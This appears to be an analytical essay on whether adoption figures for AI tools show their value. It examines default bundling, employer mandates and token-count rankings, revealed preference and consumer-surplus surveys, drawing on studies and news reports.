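When a subscription bundles AI with other software, paying for it doesn't necessarily show that a customer values the AI. A Microsoft 365 customer who never opens Copilot still pays for a plan that includes it. From January 2025 customers could turn Copilot off, but doing so didn't lower their bill.

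### What people do when they can choose

If few people switched a feature off, that would be weak evidence that they like it, because most people leave settings alone. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to donate. When it was to donate, 82% remained donors. When people had to choose with no default, 79% agreed.

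The results show that a default can change the answer a lot, but can also be close to what people would choose. Google, Meta and Microsoft could find out what their users would choose by asking each one once whether to show an AI feature. The share who said yes would be more informative than the share who left the feature on, since some of those people may not have found the setting to turn it off.

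Microsoft's refund offer came close to such a test. Every customer who received the e-mail could keep Copilot or give it up and get back A$40 to A$50 a year, so the number who gave it up would show roughly how many valued it at less than that. Microsoft does not appear to have published the number. It would also undercount dissatisfied customers, because keeping Copilot required no action and Office Watch reported that some links in the e-mails didn't work.

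Businesses have a clearer choice because they pay separately for the full version of Copilot in Microsoft 365. *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft had 15 million paid Copilot seats among 450 million commercial subscribers in January 2026, or 3.3%. The product, listed at $30 per user per month, had been on sale for a little over two years. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, concluded that Office gave Microsoft little advantage in persuading people to pay for AI. He noted that ChatGPT had about 35 million paying users by the summer of 2025 without an older product to attract them.

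The 3.3% figure isn't directly comparable with the share of ChatGPT users who pay, because it includes office workers who have never used Copilot. Microsoft says "multiples more" people use Copilot Chat, a free version included with their subscriptions. If three times as many people used Copilot Chat as had paid seats, Copilot would have 60 million users at work, a quarter of them with paid seats. Microsoft didn't give the multiple, so the true share could be much lower. Either way, most businesses that already had Microsoft 365 had not bought the full product for most of their staff.

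The 3.3% also reflects managers' decisions rather than workers' preferences. A manager might decide against buying Copilot because of its price or security concerns, even if staff want it. The choices of workers with free access to several assistants would be better evidence, because price and permission wouldn't affect which one they opened. The comparison would be fairest if all the assistants could read the same company files and e-mail, since workers might otherwise choose Copilot for its access. Workers might also choose ChatGPT because they already used it at home.

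Businesses do buy AI from the companies that supply their office software. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported more than eight million paid seats of Gemini Enterprise, a separate product for building and using AI agents, four months after its launch. That is about two million a month, compared with an average of roughly 600,000 for Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Gemini Enterprise launched two years after Copilot, when the technology was better and more companies had budgets for it. It also replaced an earlier Google product, whose customers' seats may be included in the eight million.

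### Earlier bundles

In September 2014 Apple added the U2 album *Songs of Innocence* to the libraries of about 500 million iTunes customers. So many people objected that within a week Apple released a tool for deleting it. A month after adding the album, Apple said that 81 million customers, about one in six, had heard at least some of it through Apple's services, and 26 million, about one in 20, had downloaded all of it. Bundling can therefore produce a large audience even when only a small share of the people it reaches use the product.

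Google+, the social network that Google launched in 2011, is closer to the AI cases because Google kept publishing user counts for it. The company created Google+ profiles for new Gmail accounts and for a time required a profile to comment on YouTube. In October 2013 it announced 540 million monthly active users "across Google", a total that included people who used Google+ features inside other products. Only 300 million had looked at the network's own feed of posts, so 44% of the total were counted as users without having viewed it.

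The short time people spent on Google+ was an early sign of trouble. The research firm comScore estimated that in early 2012 visitors on personal computers spent about three minutes a month on Google+ and more than six hours on Facebook. When Google announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. People came to Google+ by default, but few of their friends posted there, so they had little reason to stay.

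Microsoft began including Internet Explorer with Windows in the mid-1990s, when most people used Netscape's browser. By 2002 Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the market, and people actively used it for hours every week. Being the default helped, but Netscape also charged businesses for its browser until 1998, and by then many reviewers thought Microsoft's had become better. An American appeals court still ruled in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly, partly by making its browser difficult to remove.

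People who bought a PC in 2000 wanted to use the web, and the default, Internet Explorer, determined which browser they used. Google+ needed people to form a new habit, and most didn't. AI Overviews resembles Internet Explorer because people who search already want an answer. An assistant in WhatsApp is more like Google+, since few people open WhatsApp to talk to a machine. Copilot in Word falls between the two, since people open Word to write and some of them want help with it.

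Internet Explorer's lead lasted about a decade. Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006, and people began to download Firefox and later Google's Chrome, which overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in 2012 by StatCounter's measure. From 2010 Microsoft also had to show European Windows users a screen offering several browsers, under an agreement with the European Commission. Many businesses stayed with Internet Explorer because their internal websites worked only in it. Chatbots don't tie customers to them in that way, but an assistant that can read a company's files and e-mail may be similarly hard to leave.

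### The case for defaults

A default can help people who would like a product but would never have looked for it. A quarter of respondents in Bick and colleagues' 2024 surveys had never heard of generative AI, so they could not have chosen it. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people rarely discover new uses on their own, which also supports putting AI where people already work. Someone who would never think of asking a chatbot to shorten a letter may press a "shorten" button beside it.

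Turning an AI assistant on by default helps people who would find it useful but wouldn't look for it, and it annoys people who don't want it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users would find the assistant useful, but only 80 would look for it. Turning it on for everyone reaches the other 120, and if it is worth $50 a year to each of them, they gain $6,000 a year. The 800 who don't want it lose a little time and attention, and the default does more good than harm if they value that loss at less than $7.50 a year each. An off switch that is easy to find reduces the loss without reducing the gain.

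If the company also raises the price by $30 a year, the 800 people who don't want the assistant pay a total of $24,000 a year for it, four times what the 120 new users gain before paying their own share. The company receives that money, so it isn't wasted, but customers as a group are worse off. A cheaper plan without the assistant would avoid most of their loss if customers know about it.

The gain also depends on people going on to use the feature deliberately. For example, a Gmail user might first see Gemini in an automatic summary and later open the Gemini app to plan a holiday. Google could measure how often this happens by following people from their first summary and counting how many later open the app. A randomly chosen group without the summaries would show how many would have opened it anyway.

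## AI use that employers encourage or require

Employers can influence AI use more than software companies can. Microsoft can add a Copilot button to an office worker's software, but the worker's manager can forbid AI, pay for it, recommend it, require it or make a promotion depend on it. Surveys of AI use at work, such as the one by Bick and colleagues, count people who use AI against their employer's wishes together with people who would face consequences for not using it.

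| Employer's policy | Example | What a count of weekly users measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids or ignores AI | Staff use their own ChatGPT accounts | Part of the real use, because some people hide it |
| Pays for optional licences | Firms in Microsoft's Copilot trial | How many people find the tool worth opening |
| Encourages use | Managers recommend AI and suggest uses | Usefulness, plus a wish to please the manager |
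| Sets a usage target | Amazon's goal for its developers | Mostly compliance |
| Judges staff on their use | Accenture's rule for senior promotions | Mostly how much people want the promotion |

Unsanctioned use is good evidence that workers find AI useful, since they risk a reprimand and may pay for it themselves, but it is hard to count. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, which sells advice on AI. Of the employees who used AI, 57% said they had hidden it and presented AI-generated work as their own. Their employers may not find this use helpful, as they might have wanted the work done another way.

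Rules can also keep use below the level workers would choose. Bick and colleagues found that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, while a common measure of what AI can do predicted 61%. They suggest privacy rules and the consequences of errors explain such gaps. Low use in a hospital office is therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't help there.

At the other extreme, some employers tie promotion to AI use. In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Senior staff hoping to join the firm's leadership would need to show "regular adoption" of the tools. Two people familiar with the policy called some of them "broken slop generators". Employees who agree but want a promotion still have a reason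 to log in every week.

Other companies ask for results as well as use. Burleigh (2026), in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, reports that KPMG's managers assess employees' use of AI in annual reviews, and that Amazon's home-security business, Ring, requires promotion applicants to explain how they use AI. Meta planned to judge its staff on "AI-driven impact" from 2026. Workers can exaggerate what AI helped them achieve, but they have to describe some achievement, which logging in doesn't require.

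Accenture's policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. The company could therefore estimate the policy's effect by comparing how log-ins changed after February among covered and exempt senior staff. If weekly use rose from 40% to 75% among covered staff and from 40% to 50% among exempt staff, the policy would account for about 25 points of the 35-point rise.

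### Research on voluntary and mandatory technology

Researchers were studying why people use technology at work long before generative AI. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, proposed what became known as the Technology Acceptance Model. It explains use by people's beliefs that a system will improve their job performance and take little effort. Davis tested the model in two studies with a total of 152 users of four computer programs. Perceived usefulness had a correlation with use of 0.63 in the first study and 0.85 in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For perceived ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Participants reported their own current use in the first study and predicted their future use in the second.

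If Davis is right that people mostly use what they think will help them, use is a reasonable sign of value, but only when people are free to decide. In *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, Venkatesh and Davis (2000) followed 156 people at four organisations that were introducing new systems. Use was voluntary at two and mandatory at two. They questioned people before the system arrived, then one month and three months afterwards. They also measured social pressure, meaning how far people thought that others who mattered to them expected them to use the system.

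Social pressure directly raised people's intention to use the system only where use was mandatory, and the effect had faded by the third month. Pressure also worked indirectly, because people tended to believe a system was useful after hearing so from others. The sample was small, with about 40 people per organisation, but later tests in other workplaces found the same difference between voluntary and mandatory use. A company that announces an AI requirement and measures use a month later may therefore be measuring how staff respond to what they think their managers want.

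When people have no choice about using a technology, their attitude toward it can stop affecting how much they intend to use it. *Do I Really Have To?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) surveyed bank employees who had to use a new computer system. Employees who disliked it intended to use it about as much as those who liked it. Their dislike could still do harm, for example if they used the system badly or resented the managers who imposed it.

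The bank's employees needed their system to do their jobs, so their use at least produced work. Most people can do their jobs without a chatbot, so an employee who is required to use AI can comply by asking it a pointless question.

### Encouragement and the gap between America and Europe

Most employers who promote AI encourage its use rather than require it. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries to find out why Americans use AI more, collecting about 3,000 responses per country in January and February 2026. In the United States, 43% of workers used generative AI at work, compared with an average of 32% in Europe, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom.

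The survey asked workers whether their employer encouraged AI use, provided AI tools or offered training. Encouragement was the strongest predictor of use. Among workers with no tools or training from their employer, 47% of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who weren't. Tools were a weaker predictor, with 21% of workers using AI if their employer provided a tool but neither encouragement nor training.

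Differences in encouragement were large enough to account for most of the transatlantic gap in adoption. In the United States 42% of employees received both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. If encouragement raises use by 37 points, as the difference between 47% and 10% might suggest, then encouraging 25 more workers in every 100 would raise a country's adoption rate by about nine points. The average gap between the United States and the six European countries was 10.9 points. In a formal version of this calculation, which also included workers' age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size, encouragement accounted for 80% of the gap.

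Those other characteristics accounted for 55% of the gap when encouragement was left out of the calculation. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because they come from separate calculations and overlap. Employers probably encourage AI more often in the occupations and large firms where people are more likely to use it anyway.

Bick and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. Employers may encourage AI where they can see that it helps, in which case its usefulness would explain both the encouragement and the use. Workers who already use AI may be more likely to notice or remember their employer's support, and some may have persuaded a reluctant employer to support it. Any of these would make the effect of encouragement look larger than it is. A firm could test the effect by randomly choosing which departments' managers promote AI first.

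"Encouragement" also covers anything from a friendly e-mail to a warning, so the 47% may include people who felt they had no choice. But the survey offers some evidence that encouragement works partly by informing people. Non-users in the United States were less likely than those in Europe to say they had not heard of AI or that it wasn't useful for their job.

Few surveys ask workers directly about pressure to use AI. Howdy.com, a recruitment firm, surveyed about 1,000 American professionals in 2025, and roughly one in six said they sometimes pretended to use it. The survey was small and commercial, but it shows that surveys can overstate AI use as well as understate it. Employees may claim to use AI because their managers expect it, just as students may hide their use because they think it is frowned upon.

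In Gallup's surveys of American employees, the share counted as AI users depends heavily on the frequency threshold. The overall rate includes anyone who uses AI in their job at least a few times a year. In the last quarter of 2025, 26% of employees used it at least a few times a week, including 12% who used it daily, and 49% never used it.

### What licence holders do when use is optional

Workers' use of an AI assistant is closer to voluntary when their employer pays for it but doesn't require them to use it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind of use among 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms gave a randomly chosen half of these workers a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. Microsoft's records showed who used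 it over the next six months. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

| Test | Share of licence holders who passed |
|---|---|
| Used Copilot at least once in six months | about 90% |
| Used it in the peak week, soon after getting access | 55% |
| Used it in a typical week of the last two months | about 37% |
| Used it every week | 1.6% |

The early peak probably reflects curiosity and the training sessions that some firms ran. Weekly use then fell by about a third and levelled off. The 37% who used Copilot in a given week were not the same people each time. Most licence holders found some use for it, but the median holder used it in 39% of the weeks and hardly anyone used it in all of them. Licence holders as a group still spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on e-mail than colleagues without a licence.

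Copilot use varied widely between firms. The average licence holder used it in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Which firm people worked for explained 26% of the variation in individual use, while their earlier habits with e-mail, meetings and documents explained 12% and industry explained less than 5%. Even optional use therefore seems to depend heavily on the employer. Dillon and colleagues had no data on the firms' training or management, which may account for much of the difference between firms.

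These results come from the first year of Copilot, and later versions are better. The firms volunteered for the trial and may have picked workers who were keen to try AI, which would raise use. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time, so the typical licence holder had only one close colleague who also had Copilot.

In government trials, many more people wanted to keep an AI assistant than used it every day. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency gave Copilot to more than 7,600 public servants in the first half of 2024. At the end, 86% of survey respondents wanted to keep it, but only about a third were using it daily. In the UK, the Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it. In a smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade over the same months,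 about two-thirds of licence holders used Copilot at least once a week and 30% at least once a day.

A civil servant can say yes to keeping a licence without paying for it or using it, so the answer is weaker evidence of value than opening the program. Most of the department's licence holders had volunteered, which may explain why their weekly use was so much higher than the 37% in the Microsoft trial. The department evaluated its own purchase and found no robust evidence that time savings had made it more productive.

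### Targets and token rankings

In 2025 and 2026, some technology companies began measuring their employees' AI use in *tokens*, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, each about three-quarters of a word. AI companies charge by the token, so a customer can rank its employees by AI use with numbers already in its bill.

According to Munis (2026), a Meta employee built such a ranking, called "Claudeonomics", on the company's internal network. It covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that the total passed 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period. That averages about 700 million tokens per employee, or nearly 18 million words a day, whereas someone reading for eight hours at 250 words a minute would read 120,000 words.

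Most of those tokens must therefore have passed between pieces of software. An AI agent editing a program rereads the relevant files, and often its own earlier work, at every step, which adds to the count. The top user used 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the average. Some employees left agents running for hours to increase their totals, according to The Decoder.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal rankings, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Employees told the newspaper that colleagues were raising their scores by running unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents. Amazon had told staff that it would not use the token figures in performance evaluations, but several believed that managers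 were watching the figures anyway.

According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon later closed one of the rankings, Kirorank, which it described as a test dashboard it had never officially approved. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Meta's ranking disappeared after the technology publication The Information reported on it. Gergely's *The Pulse* describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce running up their token use for the same reason.

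Roytburg links these cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Developers who aren't ranked on their AI use mostly use it when they expect it to help, so heavy use is a rough sign of usefulness. Ranking gives them a second reason to use it, and usage counts can't separate the two. A token target is also easier to abuse than a weekly log-in target, because an agent can use tokens pointlessly all night.

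Ranking employees by token count also rewards waste among people doing real work. A developer who solves a problem with one well-chosen request ranks below one whose agent needs 50 attempts. Using an expensive model for simple e-mails doesn't help the company, but it can add to a bill that managers take as a sign of enthusiasm.

Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. If that is right, the company paid twice as much for at least five times the output. But Bosworth was describing one exceptional engineer, and he didn't explain how he measured productivity. An engineer like that could also rank next to someone who left an agent running overnight.

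By the middle of 2026, several companies were more worried about the cost. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), and then limited use. Meta and AT&T also capped their employees' use, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain & Company said her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). She gave the example of a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. If that doubled every two months, the company would be spending $256 million a month after a year.

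Caps distort usage counts in the opposite direction. A developer who would use twice the permitted amount stops at the limit and is counted the same as one who needed only that much. A company that replaced rankings with caps could therefore report falling use even if its staff found AI as useful as before.

The caps came shortly before American workers' use of AI fell between May and August 2026, but they are unlikely to explain much of the fall. Only a small minority of workers have token budgets, and a cap limits how much workers use AI rather than whether they use it.

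Padding also adds to AI companies' revenue, since Anthropic and OpenAI earn as much from a pointless token as from a useful one. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, doubts that the large technology companies account for a disproportionate share of that revenue. Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the quarter after the caps began, which is consistent with padding being a small part of that revenue. Amazon still has a reason to welcome high usage figures, because it invests in Anthropic and sells AI services.

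### What remains when a target ends

Dropping a usage target is the clearest way to find out how much use it produced. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees asks everyone to log in to its AI assistant at least once a week, and 900 do. After a year it drops the target, and three months later 300 still log in every week.

While the target lasted, at least 600 of the company's 900 weekly users logged in because of it. The supplier could still have presented the company as a model customer, since its adoption rate was 90% and its retention curve was almost flat. If each of those 600 users spent three minutes a week on a pointless log-in, together they wasted 30 hours of working time a week.

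The target didn't necessarily fail, since some of the 300 may have learned to use the assistant only because they had to. That depends on how many people used it before.

| Weekly users before the target | During the target | Three months after it ended | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 300 | 200 more |
| 300 | 900 | 300 | none |
| 400 | 900 | 300 | 100 fewer |

In the first case, the target may have introduced 200 people to a tool they went on to use by choice. In the second, it produced a year of log-ins but no lasting use. The third could happen if the requirement discouraged people from using the tool. A company that measures use only after setting the target can't distinguish these cases.

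Even a record of earlier use leaves some doubt about a target's effect, because AI tools improve and people hear about them from friends. Suppose the number of weekly users rises from 100 to 300 at an office with a target, and from 100 to 250 over the same period at a similar office without one. The target would then account for only 50 of the first office's 200 extra users. The 300 may also include people who keep logging in because they suspect, as Amazon's staff did, that someone is still checking.

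### The office computer

Office computers also spread mainly because employers bought them. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and about half did in 1997, according to the government surveys that Bick and colleagues used for their comparison with AI. Many of these workers had no choice, such as clerks whose employers moved the accounts onto a computer.

Computers proved valuable even though employers required their use, so required use is not evidence that a technology is useless. But the number of users would have been a poor guide to how valuable computers were or when the benefits would arrive. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, when nearly half of workers were already using computers.

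The benefits of computers also depended on management. *Mind the Gap* cites research by Bloom and others which found that American firms invested more in information technology than European ones in the 1990s and 2000s, and that differences in management accounted for most of their advantage. Bresnahan and others found that computers raised productivity mainly at firms that also reorganised, for example by letting staff make more decisions.

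Employers' spending on computers was stronger evidence of the machines' value than the number of workers who used them. Each computer cost a substantial sum, and firms kept replacing them when they could have gone back to paper. AI subscriptions are cheaper, and many firms have had them for only a year or two, so fewer have made an equally informed decision to renew.

In the 1980s, some employers counted the keystrokes of data-entry clerks, a practice similar to token rankings. The US Office of Technology Assessment examined keystroke counting in *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987). Keystroke counts were a flawed measure, but they were much more closely connected to finished work than token counts are, because a clerk's keystrokes mostly produced records that the employer wanted.

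### Why requiring use can make sense

Luria thinks employers have good reason to push workers to use AI. He argues that people are set in their ways and most won't try something new without an incentive, although he considers token rankings unhealthy. Workers who have never learned to use an AI assistant can't easily judge its value. Those with more experience of AI do use it for more of their tasks, though people who started early may have been keener to begin with.

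In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues found that workers whose employers offered AI training were no more likely to use AI than other workers, after accounting for whether employers encouraged AI use and provided tools. The survey doesn't record how good the training was, and a week of practice might increase use even if an hour-long video doesn't. The finding is also about whether people use AI at all, so it doesn't show whether training helped existing users do better work.

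Executives at the large accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior staff were harder to persuade to use AI than junior staff, partly because they were attached to established ways of working. If so, requiring AI use might help the people who would otherwise be slowest to discover its benefits. But senior staff may also have less use for AI, since they spend more of their time advising clients and managing people.

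An employer may also see gains that individual workers don't. Jonathan Grudin (1988), in *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, described early electronic calendars that could find a meeting time automatically. The manager who called the meeting saved time, but only if everyone else did the work of keeping an online calendar that many of them didn't need. Each person had good reason to refuse, but the group might have been better off if everyone had taken part.

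An AI summary of a meeting may be much more valuable to a colleague who missed it than to those who attended. In the Microsoft trial, the share of Copilot users who used it in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat program, was higher in firms where more people used Copilot. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot in Teams may be worth more when several people use it together. If so, people would undervalue it while few of their colleagues had it, and a firm might benefit from giving it to a whole team at once.

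A reluctant worker may be right about problems that the employer doesn't see, such as the time colleagues spend correcting a plausible but wrong report. But workers may also avoid a tool that helps the company because finishing early could bring them more work instead of a shorter day, or because they fear that the employer will need fewer people. Reluctance is therefore no more reliable than compliance as a measure of a tool's value to the company.

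An employer could require people to try an assistant without distorting its usage figures for long. It could choose half its teams at random, require them to use the assistant on their own tasks for a month, and then make use optional for everyone. Usage in the two groups several months later would show whether the required month had created lasting users. Comparing the groups' finished work, such as claims settled correctly or software faults fixed, would show whether the company had gained anything from it.

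## When usage is evidence of value

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. If people give something up to use a product instead of the alternatives, the product must be worth at least what they gave up. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT when a free version exists presumably expects the paid version to be worth at least $20 a month more.

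Let V be the value of a product to a person, A the value of their best alternative, and c the extra cost of choosing the product. Choosing it implies

V − A ≥ c

Paying for a subscription shows only the minimum value a person places on it. The paid version may be worth $21 a month more to them than the free one, or $2,000 more. The choice also shows value only relative to the alternative. A person who picks ChatGPT over Gemini shows which one they prefer, but not how much they would miss chatbots if all of them disappeared.

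People give up only time to use a free chatbot. Sensor Tower estimates that the average ChatGPT user spends 215 minutes a month on it. If they could have spent that time on something worth $10 an hour to them, ChatGPT must be worth at least about $36 a month to them. But nobody observes what people's spare time is worth, and at $1 an hour the minimum is less than $4.

### Free choice, real costs and known alternatives

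The inference works only if people can refuse the product, give something up to use it, and know what else they could choose.

| Condition | Default use | Required use |
|---|---|---|
| The person can refuse | Sometimes, by finding a setting or leaving the whole product | Only by risking a promotion or a job |
| Using it costs the person something | Almost nothing | Some effort, which they may make only to please the employer |
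| The person knows the alternatives | Often not, because they may not notice that they are using AI | Makes little difference, because the employer picks the product |

An AI summary above a list of search results can fail all three tests. A weekly log-in that counts towards promotion takes effort, but it shows how much the worker values the promotion, not the product. The employer's decision to renew the contract at full price is better evidence of the product's value, because the employer is free to refuse.

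In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that people's actions suggest from those that reflect their real interests. The two are more likely to differ when people accept a default, face a complicated choice, have little experience of the options or respond to marketing. Defaults affect retirement saving as well as organ donation. At four American companies, automatically enrolling new employees raised participation in savings plans by 50 to 67 percentage points.

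Lack of experience is a particular problem with chatbots because people usually learn what is good for them from feedback, and chatbot users don't always get it. A cook soon finds out whether a chatbot's recipe works, but someone who asks about a tenancy agreement may never learn that the answer was wrong.

### Habit

People may also keep using a product because they started with it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 users of AI assistants in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit. ChatGPT was the most widely used assistant, but its users were no more satisfied than those of its closest rivals. They rated it an average of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for the Chinese assistant DeepSeek.

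ChatGPT led in how early people had found it. It was the first AI assistant that 72% of its users had tried, and 56% had used it for more than 18 months. Users who started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who started with another assistant rated it 2.82.

Awan and colleagues read this 1.34-point gap as a sign that people judge later products by the first one they tried. But people who started elsewhere may have already found an assistant they preferred and opened ChatGPT only occasionally. People who started with ChatGPT, disliked it and left are also missing from its ratings. The comparison covers only 139 ChatGPT users, and most respondents were enthusiasts who used AI every day, so it is weak evidence about ordinary users. A stronger test would be to assign new users an assistant at random and check which one they were using a year later.

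### Use that people would rather avoid

People sometimes do things that they had planned not to do. Beshears and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person gives anything that happens later half the weight of something that happens now. Their example is an investment, but the same numbers fit a student who could have a chatbot write an essay. Suppose the chatbot saves effort worth 4 units on the day and costs 6 units of learning that the student will miss later. A week ahead, both are in the future, so using it looks like a bad idea:

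½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1

On the day, the saved effort counts in full:

4 − ½ × 6 = +1

Suppose a student plans each time not to use a chatbot, then uses it anyway. The company's records would show a loyal, retained user. One way to detect this is to let people set a limit on their own use a week in advance. If many did, their daily use would be a poor guide to what they want.

Other people's use can have a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers could later make each student a real offer, so the answers mattered. They then asked about giving up the app together with every other participant at the student's university.

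| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User gives it up alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| Researchers also ask other participants to give it up | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participants give it up, average for users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants give it up, average including non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The researchers call this a *product market trap*, in which people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer it didn't exist. Among users who wished everyone could leave, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% of such Instagram users and 40% of such TikTok users. The researchers found no such trap for a maps app, which only 5% of participants wished did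 not exist.

The size of the effect depends on the question asked. In the campus experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end. Students also see each other every day, so they probably feel more pressure to use the app than older users do.

Pupils compete for grades, so one pupil's use of a chatbot for schoolwork can leave those without one worse off, whereas using one to plan a holiday doesn't. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the UK how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child, which normally cost $60. The parents could win the subscription or a cash bonus, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

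Parents offered more when they imagined more of their child's peers using AI. Raising the imagined share of teenagers from 20% to 80% increased the average offer by more than 60%, or about $11. That implies an average of roughly $18 at 20% and $29 at 80%, so most of the value parents saw did not depend on the rise in peer use. Follow-up experiments found little sign that parents took wide use as evidence of quality.

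Before making their offers, some of the parents read about a study in which students with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a mathematics test taken without it. Reading this made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills but barely changed what they would pay. Of those who read about the study, 57% would prefer a world where no students could use AI, compared with 44% of those who did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, the researchers think companies may face similar pressure and overinvest in AI to avoid falling behind.

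### Errors that users miss

Use shows what people believe a product does for them, and those beliefs can be wrong. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, were 19% less likely to solve a task beyond its ability. A consultant who never learned that the answer was wrong would have no reason to stop using the model. Fewer tasks are beyond newer models, but users still can't always tell which ones.

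Parents in the subscription experiment made a similar mistake about learning. Before the warning, they expected on average that using AI would improve students' quantitative reasoning. The study they were asked about, of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, had found that unrestricted AI reduced test scores by 17% once students lost access to it. An AI tutor that guided students without giving them the answers did little or no lasting harm.

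### Asking what people would accept

Because observed use leaves so much uncertain, economists also try to measure value directly. *Consumer surplus* is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For a product people already have, economists can estimate this surplus by asking how much they would have to be paid to give the product up for a month. This amount is their *willingness to accept*. A subscriber who gets $50 of value from a $20 plan has a surplus of $30, and should accept $30 to go without it, because they would also save the $20.

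Collis and Brynjolfsson, in *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, estimated the American consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 from a survey in which each user answered one question, whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for a payment of a randomly chosen amount. Collis gives the results in the slides *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*.

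| Payment for a month without AI | Share who would keep AI | Share who would take the payment |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| $3 | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| $7 | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| $20 | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| $55 | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| $150 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| $400 | 12.2% | 87.8% |

The average value per user is the area under this curve:

average value = the sum, over every dollar up to the highest offer, of the share who would refuse that amount

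Joining the points with straight lines gives $98 a month, the average Collis reports. Multiplying that by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives $97 billion a year.

This average is far from typical. About 44% of users would give up AI for $1, so their use is very weak evidence of how much they value it. On the same straight-line calculation, the 27.5% who would refuse $150 account for about nine-tenths of the total. Half of the $98 comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the curve is based on only two points.

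The estimate for 2024 is probably too high, because it seems to use a valuation from 2025. Collis dates the survey to the end of 2024, but *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same $98 for July 2025, with a median of $3.39, close to where the curve above crosses 50%. The paper's smaller survey from December 2024 had a median of only $0.52. However, the estimate's 82.3 million users are 40% of American adults under 65, and Bick and colleagues later revised that adoption rate to 45%, which would raise the total to $109 billion.

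Newer surveys give larger totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the surplus at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. Over that period, the number of users rose from 99 million to 115 million, the average value rose to $124.50 a month, and the median rose to $11.48. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The average value fell slightly after March, so the later growth came from new users. They probably use AI less than earlier users do, and frequency of use was the strongest predictor of value in the March survey.

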